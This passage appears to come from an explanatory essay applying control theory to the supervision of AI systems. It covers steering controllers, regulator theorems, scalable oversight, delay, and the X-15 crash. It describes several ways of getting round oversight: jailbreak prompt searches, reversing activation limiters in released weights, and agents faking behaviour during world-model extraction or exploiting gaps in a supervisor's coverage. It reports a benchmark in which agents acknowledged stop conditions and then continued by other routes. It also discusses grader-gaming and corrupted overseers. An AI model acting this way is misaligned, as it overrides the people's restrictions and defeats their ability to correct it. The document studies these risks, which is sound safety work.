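where h is the list of activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the sum to labelled examples. The reading z might represent negativity in a text or the speed of a robot. The developer chooses a permitted band for z. If the reading is inside the band, the controller does nothing. If it is above the upper limit, the controller adds

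(limit − z) · w / ‖w‖²

to the activations, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The same formula with the lower limit applies to readings that are too low. This is the smallest change that brings the reading back to the edge of the band.

Suppose there are only two activations, with h = (2, 1), w = (3, 4) and b = 0. The reading is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the upper limit is 5, the correction is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which changes the activations to (1.4, 0.2) and the reading to 5. This correction has length 1. To get the same reading by changing only the first activation, we would have to lower it by 1.67, which would disturb the model more.

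The controller repeats this at each layer it covers, because later layers may push the reading out of the band again. In the experiments that Amo Alonso and Pavone cite, the controller made text from Llama-3-8B less negative without making it less natural, and it slowed a simulated robot without reducing the robot's success rate. It also needs no retraining and very little computation.

The formula guarantees the sensor's reading immediately after each correction. Whether the finished text is less negative depends on how well a weighted sum captures negativity and how the rest of the network processes the altered activations. The method also chooses each correction for a single layer, without accounting for later layers.

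### Four loops inside one another

This controller acts on one of the four nested processes, or "axes", that Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish. Each axis runs on its own time scale. For example, a user might be booking a flight with an AI assistant.

| Axis | One step | Where a controller can act |
|---|---|---|
| token | from one position in the text to the next | how information carries over between positions |
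| depth | one layer of the network | activations |
| generation | one more token of the reply | the choice of token |
| interaction | one exchange with the user or the world | prompts and other outside input |

Each step of a slower loop requires a complete run of the faster ones. If the assistant's network has 32 layers and its reply is 11 tokens long, one step of interaction takes 11 steps of generation and 352 steps of depth.

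On the generation axis, a controller has to account for all the remaining text, because each token it influences changes what the model writes next. Token filters act on this axis, but they usually account for only the next token or the next few. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a more ambitious method that learns to steer towards a good final text while keeping its corrections small. In one comparison, its final error was about a tenth that of ordinary token-by-token generation.

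Amo Alonso and Pavone consider the interaction axis the hardest to govern. A developer can read and change a model's activations directly. In the flight example, a supervisor can add a message and look at the assistant's next action, but cannot see or set everything that determines what happens next, such as the airline's database or the customer's mood. The supervisor also has no equations for how these will respond. By the time a correction arrives, the faster loops have finished and the assistant may already have bought the ticket. They therefore want control at this level to be the last line of defence, with other controllers acting earlier.

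Nobody has yet combined controllers on all four axes into one coordinated system. Developers design them separately, so they can work against each other. If a user asks for a sad poem while a controller on the depth axis is limiting negativity, the request and the controller will each act as a disturbance to the other. Engineers have established methods for coordinating fast and slow control loops in other machines, but Amo Alonso and Pavone say nobody has applied them to this problem.

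### A measured attribute and an intended outcome

All of these methods steer towards a number that a function calculates from the model's output or activations. Under the definition of controllability, any two outputs with the same measurement are equally good, but the person who asked for the output often prefers one to the other.

The prompt in the formality experiment asked for a story, but the readout measured only formality. In the first printed conversation, the model's successful answer was "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which is within half a point of the requested formality but is hardly a story. In the third, its first reply was a set of formal instructions for writing a story. Neither failure affected the result. A second readout could check for a plot, but a user might still find the story dull or unsuitable for a child.

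The outcome a user wants often lies outside the text. Someone who asks for a formal letter to a landlord may really want the boiler repaired. A model could be perfectly controllable in formality, length and tone and still write letters that get no repairs, because the result also depends on the landlord. To test controllability on repairs, somebody would have to send the letters and wait, and the landlord would become part of the controlled system. A computer can sample thousands of conversations, but sending letters to thousands of landlords is hardly practical.

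Goodhart's law applies here too, so steering an attribute too hard can work against the outcome it was meant to improve. For example, a doctor might use an assistant that limits negativity when writing to a patient with a serious diagnosis. Small corrections might make the letter kinder, but larger ones might make the diagnosis sound less serious than it is.

Bhargava and colleagues' 97% figure has a similar limit. It means that for nearly every passage, a search given the right next token could find a prompt that makes the model produce it. Searches for prompts that produce wrong tokens often succeed too, so this kind of control doesn't help a user who doesn't know the answer to get a true one.

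### Whoever holds the input

A reachable set depends on which inputs are allowed, not on the intentions of the person who supplies them. If a developer can steer a model to any tone or topic with a prompt, so can an attacker who can write the same prompts. One of the search algorithms Bhargava and colleagues used came from work on *jailbreaks*, prompts that make a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Soatto and colleagues also conclude that an adversary can steer a controllable chatbot, although its designer can also use controllability to build in safeguards.

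In the resulting contest, as they describe it, the adversary tries to bring the chatbot to a toxic state in as few turns as possible, while the designer tries to delay this and to alter harmless conversations as little as possible. They argue that including toxic text in the chatbot's training helps, because the chatbot can then recognise more of the states it should avoid. They do not expect anyone to solve the full problem for today's models without simplifying it.

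Developers therefore want different reachable sets for different people. They want to be able to correct almost anything through the channels that only they control, such as the weights, activations and standing instructions. They also want harmful outputs to be unreachable through a user's prompt or a web page that an agent reads. Releasing a model's weights removes this separation. Anyone with access to the activations can use the formula for limiting negativity to require negativity instead, by moving the permitted band.

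Random sampling alone cannot establish that harmful outputs are out of reach. With two bins, safe and unsafe, a tester needs about 3,700 samples to have 95% confidence of detecting an unsafe result that one request in a thousand produces, and about 3.7 million if one request in a million produces it. An attacker can use a search algorithm to find that request instead of choosing requests at random. Cheng and colleagues suggest estimating reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a future use of their method. This would show what a particular method of attack can achieve, but the guarantee would not extend to an attacker with a better search algorithm.

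## Models of the controlled system and the capacity of its supervisor

To prevent an AI system from producing harmful outputs, a supervisor has to know something about the system and have enough different ways to respond to it. The controller in the heated room kept the temperature at 20 degrees with little knowledge and few responses. "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", the title of a theorem two cyberneticists published in 1970, seems to rule out such simple controllers.

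### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that regulating a system requires modelling it, whereas engineers had treated modelling as optional. On this view, the designer of an airport traffic regulator need not worry that modelling the airport would waste time, and a brain that keeps its owner alive must form a model of its surroundings.

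In their theorem, the system produces an event s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by *entropy*:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero bits if the same outcome always occurs, and 3 bits if eight outcomes are equally likely.

For the proof, suppose that when s occurs, the regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes outcomes for the same s. If it still varies its response to s, the variation has no effect on the outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator has one response to each s. Its response is a function of the system's behaviour,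 r = h(s), and Conant and Ashby call this function a model. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but only because those regulators are needlessly complex.

Outcomes can be predictable and still be bad. Suppose the wind pushes a boat to the left or the right. A helmsman who always steers against the wind keeps the boat on course, while one who always steers with it runs the boat aground every time. The outcomes have zero entropy in both cases, and both helmsmen count as models of the wind.

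In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) raises two further objections. The function h can be trivial, so a regulator that merely copies s counts as a model of it. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees s directly, although models are usually used to work out what a system is doing from incomplete evidence.

Wentworth then found conditions under which a regulator does need a model in this fuller sense. Suppose someone reads a weather forecast in the morning, writes one short note, and later must make a decision using only the note. If the decision will always be whether to take an umbrella, "yes" or "no" is enough. If it could also be about a picnic or a harvest, each worthwhile at a different chance of rain, the note has to record the chance of rain. Wentworth proved that if the possible decisions are varied enough, the shortest note that allows the best decision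 is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states, given the evidence. The result assumes that decisions are optimal, that information arrives in stages and that storing information carries a penalty.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repaired the theorem in another way in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment, started in the right states, stay within a permitted set of states forever. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently as it acts and senses. However, these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop and a detective who eliminates suspects both qualify, but the doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes, while the detective's beliefs reflect real knowledge.

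In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) had already objected that the original theorem defines "model" far too loosely to show that internal models are necessary. Thobani thinks a model should make predictions that represent the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

The theorem therefore does not prove that people must understand an AI system before they can regulate it. Wentworth's version suggests that how much they need to know depends on the decisions they face. A supervisor who only decides whether to hold a payment needs much less information than one who has to foresee any kind of misuse.

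### What integral action models

A related result, the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is narrower and has a firmer basis. Roughly, a controller that keeps the error at exactly zero, even when the system's parameters change, must contain a model of the process that generates the signals it has to track. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives integral action as the familiar example.

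In the heated room, the sum of past errors settles at a value that keeps the heater's output constant. The sum is therefore a model of a constant, which is enough to correct for a window that stays open. If a growing draught instead removes 0.1 degrees more each hour than it did the hour before, the heater has to add 0.1 degrees more each hour to match it. The sum contributes 0.1 times the accumulated error, so it can grow fast enough only if the error stays at 1 degree, and the room settles at 19 degrees. A second sum, which accumulates the values of the first, can produce a steadily rising output, and with suitable gains it removes the remaining error.

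The controller models only the general shape of the disturbance, not the room, which is why a thermostat can do so well with so little information. A supervisor of AI would lack even this general model, because nobody knows whether the next AI system's faults will stay constant, grow steadily or take some new form.

The internal model principle also has demanding assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reviews a version in which the controller can observe the controlled system completely and the error must eventually vanish from every starting point. A supervisor who accepts small errors does not need an exact internal model. For example, the simplest heater rule held the room at a steady 16 degrees without one.

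### World models in general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result about agents that, unlike a thermostat, can pursue many goals. An agent that succeeds at a sufficiently varied set of goals with many steps must have learned a world model, whatever its design. They define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The agent must have learned one because anyone can reconstruct these probabilities from its choices.

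For example, suppose that a robot's push opens a jammed door 70% of the time. A tester has the robot choose between two goals for its next ten pushes by pressing a button. The left button's goal is for the door to open at most k times, and the right button's goal is for it to open more than k times. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so an ideal robot presses the right button when k is 6 and the left when k is 7. From this switch, the tester can infer that the true probability is around 70%.

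Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is a true probability and n is the largest number of sub-goals in a goal, the reconstructed probability is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7 percentage points when n = 101 and at most 0.7 percentage points when n = 10,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell at about the rate the formula predicts, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

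Agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action are an exception, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't require an agent to know much about rare events. If P is one in a thousand and n is 101, the permitted error is almost five times P, so an agent could be very capable in general and still estimate the chance of a rare accident poorly.

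The original proof covers agents that do not randomise and can see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, although agents that randomise must have a failure rate below one half. The extended proof also needs fewer kinds of goals.

Richens and colleagues hope that supervisors could extract an agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. This would help most when the agent understands its environment better than its supervisors do. But the extraction relies on the agent's choices, so an agent that deliberately chose badly during the test would produce a false model. The extracted model also describes only the agent's environment, while a supervisor has to predict the agent too.

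### Optimal designs with no safety margin

A better model usually allows better control. But a controller that relies heavily on its model can fail because of a small error in the model.

The linear-quadratic regulator is fairly safe in this respect. In the one-variable example, it removes a fraction K of the deviation at each step. If its actuator is m times as strong as the designer thought, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − mK. K is always below 1, so the loop stays stable even if the actuator is twice as strong as expected.

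That regulator measures the deviation directly. When measurements are noisy, the standard design adds a Kalman filter, as in Perrier's toy model of training. The regulator and filter together are optimal if the model is exactly right, but control theorists have known since 1978 that they have no guaranteed safety margin.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, only one of which the controller measures. Let q be the price of deviations relative to the price of acting, and σ the strength of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. The loop can be stable only if

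m < 1 + 1/(f·d), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

| q and σ | Excess actuator strength that destabilises the loop |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 60 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% |

The filter predicts the effect of each correction from an assumed actuator strength. If the actuator is stronger than assumed, the filter's estimate of the hidden variable is wrong, and the regulator responds to that estimate. The more weight the designer gives to deviations, the more forceful the corrections are and the less error in the assumed strength the loop can tolerate.

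Many controllers of this type work well in practice, but engineers have to check the margin of each one. They can often widen it by designing the filter as if the system had extra noise of the right kind. This makes the controller safer if the assumed model is wrong, but reduces its performance somewhat if the model is right.

### Where an error bound would come from

Robust control makes that exchange systematic by using a stated bound on the model's error, like the earlier bound on the thermometer's error. The greater the uncertainty, the more weakly the controller has to correct deviations. In the one-variable example, any K below 1 is safe if m is at most 2. If m could be anything from 0.5 to 10, K has to stay below 0.2, and with the weakest actuator (m = 0.5) the controller then removes less than 10% of the deviation per step.

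For a machine, the bound on its behaviour comes from physics, manufacturing tolerances and tests at the extremes. An engineer who has tested a beam at 10 and 20 tonnes can be fairly confident about 15. If a language model behaves well on two prompts, nobody has a comparable reason to think it will behave well on a third that seems to lie between them. Random sampling gives a guarantee only for the kind of prompt in the sample, and the next round of training may invalidate that guarantee.

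It is easier to limit what an AI system can do through a particular actuator, for example by placing a hold on large payments. This does not require a model of the agent's reasoning, but it does require a complete list of the ways the agent can affect the world, including through any people it talks to.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of this approach is *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three components. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines them as a *world model*, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

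In the heated room example, the world model is that the room keeps between 80% and 90% of its warmth each hour and the heater adds at most 2.5 degrees. The specification is that the temperature must never exceed 25. If the temperature starts at or below 25, a verifier can prove this for every possible controller, including one that nobody understands, because the temperature an hour later is at most 0.9 × 25 + 2.5 = 25.

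The world model has to include every effect that is relevant to the specification, but it does not have to be complete or exact. Where there is uncertainty, it should, if feasible, include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. The range from 80% to 90% does this for the windows, but the proof becomes irrelevant if someone lights a fire in the room.

The main objection to the approach is that the world model may be incomplete. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model has left out something important. The overall chance of a violation could then be about 1%, and a better proof would not reduce it. Verification may be the easiest of the three parts, because a computer can check a proof far too long for a person to read. As with the safety filters, the difficulty with the specification is that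 somebody has to define harm in terms of the states the model describes.

Richens and colleagues identify another obstacle, which is that AI systems may become capable faster than people learn to model the environments those systems act in. They propose extracting a world model from the agent itself, because a more capable agent would contain a better one. The theory behind this has advanced, but Cifuentes's 2026 version still assumes a finite set of states and rules that do not change. A guarantee for an assistant that deals with customers, markets and other AI systems would need a much more general theory.

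### Requisite variety

A supervisor with a perfect model can still fail because it lacks suitable responses. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* gives the minimum number a regulator needs. Suppose there are 64 kinds of disturbance, the regulator has 8 responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then result from at most 8 disturbances, one for each response. The 64 disturbances must therefore lead to at least 64/8 = 8 outcomes, whichever responses the regulator chooses.

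In terms of entropy, the law is

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

where D is the disturbance and R is the response. If the disturbances are equally likely, H(D) is 6 bits. Eight responses provide at most 3 bits, so at least 3 bits of variety remain in the outcome. The proof is short. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance, so the response and the outcome together must contain at least as much information as the disturbance.

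Sensors impose a similar limit. If the regulator's sensor can distinguish only four groups of disturbances, a fixed rule for choosing responses will use at most four of the eight, so at least 16 outcomes remain. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists both limits among results that apply to AI, and notes that the proof of Ashby's law assumes perfect information and infinite speed. A real regulator has neither, so it will do worse than the best result the law allows.

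The condition about different outcomes matters because many useful responses violate it. A lift's emergency brake has the same effect whichever of 64 faults has occurred. If one response can turn up to k disturbances into the same outcome, the bound falls to H(D) − H(R) − log₂ k. With k = 64, the bound is zero even for a regulator with only one response.

### The argument that people cannot control far more capable AI

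The law suggests a simple argument for pessimism. A system that is much more capable than its supervisors can act in more ways than they can respond to, or even recognise. It can also act faster. A person who can check 60 decisions an hour will see only 1% of the decisions of an agent that makes 6,000 an hour, and may be late in correcting those.

Gaps in a supervisor's capacity matter more when it faces a capable adversary. If a supervisor can handle 63 out of 64 disturbances and they occur at random, it fails once in 64 times. An agent that knew about the gap and wanted to escape control would choose the remaining disturbance every time.

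In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) uses evidence from several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and agrees that easier cases have solutions. For example, a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Yampolskiy also puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and Yampolskiy found no proof that this one is.

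Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger tells it to stop. Under *explicit* control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it uses common sense and pulls over first. Under *aligned* control, it tries to infer why the passenger wants to stop, and perhaps drives to the next service station. Under *delegated* control, it decides for itself what is best for the passenger. Each successive type makes the car less likely to follow a foolish order literally, but leaves more of the decision to the car.

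A lack of proof that AI can be controlled does not prove that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who points out that a claim of impossibility has to cover every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. Brcic and Yampolskiy's own survey lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved only loosely and "under degenerate conditions". They conclude more broadly that impossibility theorems in logic rule out guarantees of 100% security. This is much weaker than claiming that AI cannot be controlled, since engineers routinely accept systems without such guarantees.

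Yampolskiy answers that partial safety is not enough when the possible harm is existential. The disagreement is then more about how reliable a supervisor has to be than about what is mathematically possible.

### Enforcing a few constraints

Requisite variety limits how precisely a regulator can determine an outcome, but a supervisor seldom needs one particular outcome. If all 8 of the remaining outcomes in Ashby's example are acceptable, the regulator has succeeded. Someone who could never beat a chess program can still make sure it stops at six o'clock. A system more capable than its supervisor may have a huge variety of possible actions, but a single response, such as removing its network access, can block many of them at once.

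This reply depends on whether the system obeys the constraint. *Position*, the 2026 paper on halting and redirecting deployed systems, tested this with a benchmark of 900 high-risk tasks. Each task gave an agent an objective and an explicit restriction or stop condition. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, mainly with GPT-5.2 as the underlying model. An agent failed if it continued towards the prohibited objective.

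| Setting | All tasks | Gathering internal information | Keeping unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| no added safeguards | 63% | 93% | 75% |
| safety-oriented skills | 58% | 90% | 71% |
| automated skill selection | 59% | 91% | 72% |

The better safeguard prevented about 45 of roughly 567 failures across 900 tasks. The agents often acknowledged a restriction, added cautious language and then continued by another route. They treated the restriction as a preference somebody had expressed in conversation.

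These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the benchmark's creators wrote the tasks with jailbreak techniques and selected the ones that created a conflict. The results are also weak evidence about limits the agent cannot ignore, because both safeguards were skills added to the agent. *Position* proposes such limits. A separate layer would check every tool call before it took effect, store earlier stop signals and log its decisions for people to inspect.

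A bank can refuse a payment without the agent's cooperation. But as with safety filters, a short list of prohibitions may miss most of what an agent can do when it can write and run programs.

### Weaker supervisors with machine help

People can also use machines to increase their capacity to supervise. Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways for a weaker supervisor, human or artificial, to reliably judge a stronger system. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of scalable oversight, lists several proposals. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In *prover-verifier games*, a strong system tries to convince a weaker one that its answer is correct, and the weaker one learns which arguments to trust. Models can also criticise their own work. In *recursive reward modelling*, reward models help train more capable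 systems, which then help produce the next reward models.

All these methods rely on work being easier to check than to do. A judge who could not find a mistake in a long calculation alone may be able to confirm it once an opponent points to the line where it occurs.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) tried to measure how far such help can go. The study treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and gives each a score on the Elo scale used in chess. A player 400 points behind on that scale can expect to win about 9% of games. A model's oversight score rises with its general ability only within a middle range. Below that range the model cannot do the task at all, and above it further ability makes no difference to the score.

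The study also analysed *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, it estimated these rates of successful oversight:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the overseen systems are stronger. The differences between games suggest that the rules of the contest matter a lot, but even in debate the overseer fails almost half the time. The consequences of a success or a failure also matter. An overseer that catches one sabotage attempt in ten may be useful if the first detection leads to a shutdown and the system has to try many times, but it is nearly useless if a single undetected attempt is enough.

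Nesting reduces the gap at each step but adds steps. If a chain needs all ten of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a corrupted overseer might deliberately approve a corrupted successor, so one early failure could undermine every later step.

The games are also simpler than real supervision, where people may not know which contest they are in. The results are better evidence about how quickly oversight weakens as the gap grows than about the chance of controlling any particular model.

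### Shaping the system beforehand

Because people build the AI systems they will supervise, they can reduce the variety of disturbances as well as add responses, which Ashby's regulator cannot do. If they limit an agent's tools so that only 16 of the 64 kinds of disturbance remain possible, 8 responses could reduce the outcomes to 2. If they train the agent to avoid harmful actions, the supervisor has to deal only with the cases where training failed.

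Both methods have drawbacks. An agent with fewer tools is less useful, so its owners have a reason to restore them. Yampolskiy considers restrictions on capability a temporary measure at best, and expects developers would have to build suitable motives into a superintelligence from the start. Training can instill such motives only as well as developers can measure the result, and a model that fits its behavior to what its grader rewards may appear to have the right motives when it does not.

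Shaping, constraints and machine help can also support each other. If each misses one dangerous action in ten and they fail independently, all three together miss one in a thousand. Their failures are less likely to be independent when a capable system looks for weaknesses, because the same deception might get past both the training process and the overseer.

How much of this risk is tolerable depends on whether people can recover from a failure. If an agent deletes a database that has a backup, the owners can restore the data and correct the fault, which makes another failure less likely. If a failure could be permanent, even a small risk matters if it lasts long enough. A daily chance of one in ten thousand becomes a chance of about 31% over ten years.

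## Delay, growth and systems that change themselves

Whether people can recover from a failure also depends on how soon they notice it. A controller that acts on old readings can do more harm than no controller, especially if deviations grow by themselves.

Suppose a deviation x grows by a factor a in each period, and the controller subtracts k times a reading that is d periods old:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−d)

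With a = 1.1, an uncorrected deviation grows by 10% per period. If the readings are current (d = 0), setting k to 1.1 removes the whole deviation in one step. If the same controller gets readings that are two periods old, a new deviation of 1 grows to 1.21 before the first correction takes effect. That correction reduces the deviation to 0.23, but the controller then responds to the earlier, larger values and pushes it to −0.96, −2.4 and −2.9 over the next three periods. After ten periods the deviation is 6.2, compared with 2.6 without a controller.

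A weaker correction would have worked, but the range of workable corrections shrinks as the delay grows:

| Delay d | Values of k that make the deviation die out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.1 to 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.1 to 0.116 |
| 10 or more | none |

The lower limit stays at 0.1 because a weaker correction cannot keep up with the growth. The upper limit falls because a strong correction overshoots before the controller can measure its effect. A workable k exists only if a < 1 + 1/d, so with 10% growth no k works once the delay reaches ten periods. *On Delay-Dependent Stability Conditions for a Three-Term Linear Difference Equation* (Čermák and Tomášek, 2014) derives explicit conditions for equations of this kind, including the critical delay at which they lose stability.

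Delay is much less serious if deviations do not grow. For a = 1, an exact formula in Matsunaga, *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, gives upper limits on the correction gain of 2, 1 and 0.618 for delays of 0, 1 and 2. The limit falls to 0.15 at a delay of ten but stays above zero for any delay. A controller can therefore cope with any delay in this case by making small enough corrections, whereas small corrections cannot keep up with a growing deviation.

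A good predictive model relaxes these limits. A controller with the growth factor and a record of its own corrections can calculate the present deviation from an old reading and correct that instead. But errors in the model compound over the delay. If the model uses 8% growth per period when the true rate is 10%, and the reading is ten periods old, the controller will underestimate an uncorrected deviation by 17%. Prediction also cannot reveal a disturbance that no reading shows yet. With 10% growth and a delay of ten periods, a new deviation of 1 will have grown to 2.6 by the time the controller receives the first reading that shows it.

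### Bode's integral

Even a controller with current readings cannot reduce every error. Engineers classify disturbances by frequency, so a steady wind is a slow disturbance and a series of gusts is a fast one. The *sensitivity* S at a given frequency is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. Feedback helps where S is below 1 and makes things worse where it is above 1. For a linear system with one feedback loop, whose parts cannot respond infinitely fast, *Bode's integral* fixes the total:

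∫ ln S(ω) dω = π · (sum of p)

The integral covers all frequencies ω from zero upwards, and each p is the rate at which one of the system's unstable motions grows without correction. For a system that is stable without feedback, the right-hand side is zero. If feedback halves the effect of disturbances on such a system over a band of frequencies one unit wide, that band contributes −0.69, so other frequencies have to contribute +0.69. For example, the loop might amplify disturbances by 10% over a band 7.3 units wide. For an unstable system, the right-hand side is positive, so the loop has to amplify disturbances more than it suppresses them.

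In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture from 1989, Stein (2003) compares a control designer, who can move amplification between frequencies but never get rid of it, to a ditch digger moving dirt. Stein argues that real equipment follows its design only up to some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth. Nearly all the amplification therefore has to fit below that frequency, although in theory the designer could spread it thinly over an unlimited range.

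This explains why people can balance a broom on one hand but not a pencil. A stick of length L with all its weight at the top falls away from upright at a rate p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein assumes a person can respond accurately to movements of up to about two cycles per second. If the person spreads the amplification evenly over that range, the formula gives S = e^(p/4).

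| Length of stick | Growth rate p, per second | Lowest possible amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 30 cm | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 12 |

The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was about as hard to keep steady as the 30 cm stick. Its growth rate reached 6 per second, and its hardware limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second, which is less than the ten times the growth rate that Stein recommends as a rule of thumb. Bode's integral implies that any controller with adequate performance would have to amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75, which was too much for the usual safety margins. Several design teams discovered this limit only late in the project because their automated design tools did not show it. Officials relaxed the requirements to let the aircraft fly, and it completed 374 flights without incident.

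The actuator may also be too weak to correct a large deviation. In the example with 10% growth, suppose the controller can change x by at most 1 per period. A deviation above 10 grows by more than 1 per period, so no controller with this limit can bring it back, however accurate its readings are. A system that looks stable after small disturbances may therefore be impossible to recover after a large one.

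Stein interprets the 1986 Chernobyl accident this way. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Written rules prohibited sustained operation in this range, but during a test the operators let the power fall far below the limit and switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the control system inserted its available rods at full speed, but they moved too slowly and had too little effect. Stein estimates that the power was doubling in less than half a second. He criticises the designers for relying on written rules when they could have built reliable hardware to enforce them.

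### Controllers that adjust themselves

The examples so far have a fixed growth factor, but many systems change over time. In *adaptive control*, the controller adjusts its own settings to handle such changes. An adaptive heater, for example, might increase its gain if the room warmed up more slowly than expected. Engineers then need to know less in advance, but the adjustment adds a second feedback loop that can also become unstable.

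In the late 1970s, theorists proved that several adaptive methods were stable, provided designers knew certain facts about the system's structure, such as a bound on its complexity. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that such methods could become unstable when the system had fast dynamics that the designers had left out of their model. Every physical system has some dynamics of this kind.

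In one simulation, the controller had to hold the output at 2 while a disturbance oscillated by 0.5 in either direction. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable. The same happened with a constant disturbance. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. The time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output, so halving that disturbance would make the controller last four times as long.

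The drift comes from the rule for adjusting the gain, which multiplies the error by another signal in the loop and adds up the results over time. A persistent disturbance appears in both signals, so their product can have a nonzero average, just as the square of an oscillating quantity is positive on average even though the quantity itself averages zero. The gain therefore keeps moving in one direction even if the error never grows.

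In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Åström gave a different explanation. A constant target provides only enough information to determine one setting, but the controller was adjusting two. Many combinations of the two settings fit the data equally well, so a disturbance could shift the settings from one combination to another until they reached a dangerous one. Åström proposed either varying the target slowly, which would reveal more about the system, or stopping adaptation when the data were uninformative.

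Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use the existing methods only with safeguards, such as a backup controller known to be stable. Later researchers found partial solutions. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved a robustness result for linear systems whose state the controller can fully measure. Their method keeps the adaptive settings within fixed bounds.

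### The X-15 crash

Adaptive control had already contributed to a death in 1967 on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive system that raised its gain until the controls were about to oscillate, then tried to keep the gain there. As the aircraft descended into denser air, its control surfaces became more effective, so the system had to lower the gain.

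NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that this design had important advantages. Engineers did not need accurate aerodynamic data beforehand, and the system made re-entry smoother than the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft did. But it estimated the right gain from the oscillation in its own signals, and electrical noise in those signals could make it lower the gain too far. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so that the system raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

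On 15 November 1967, a minute after Michael Adams launched in this aircraft, an experiment on board caused an electrical disturbance. Adams reported warning lights, and the aircraft later began to drift off its heading. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, ground controllers had no heading display and did not know the aircraft was turning. One told Adams he was in "real good shape". Thirty-six seconds later, Adams reported a spin.

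The aircraft came out of the spin and still had a good chance of landing. But the adaptive system then began to oscillate and failed to lower its gain as the air became denser. It drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

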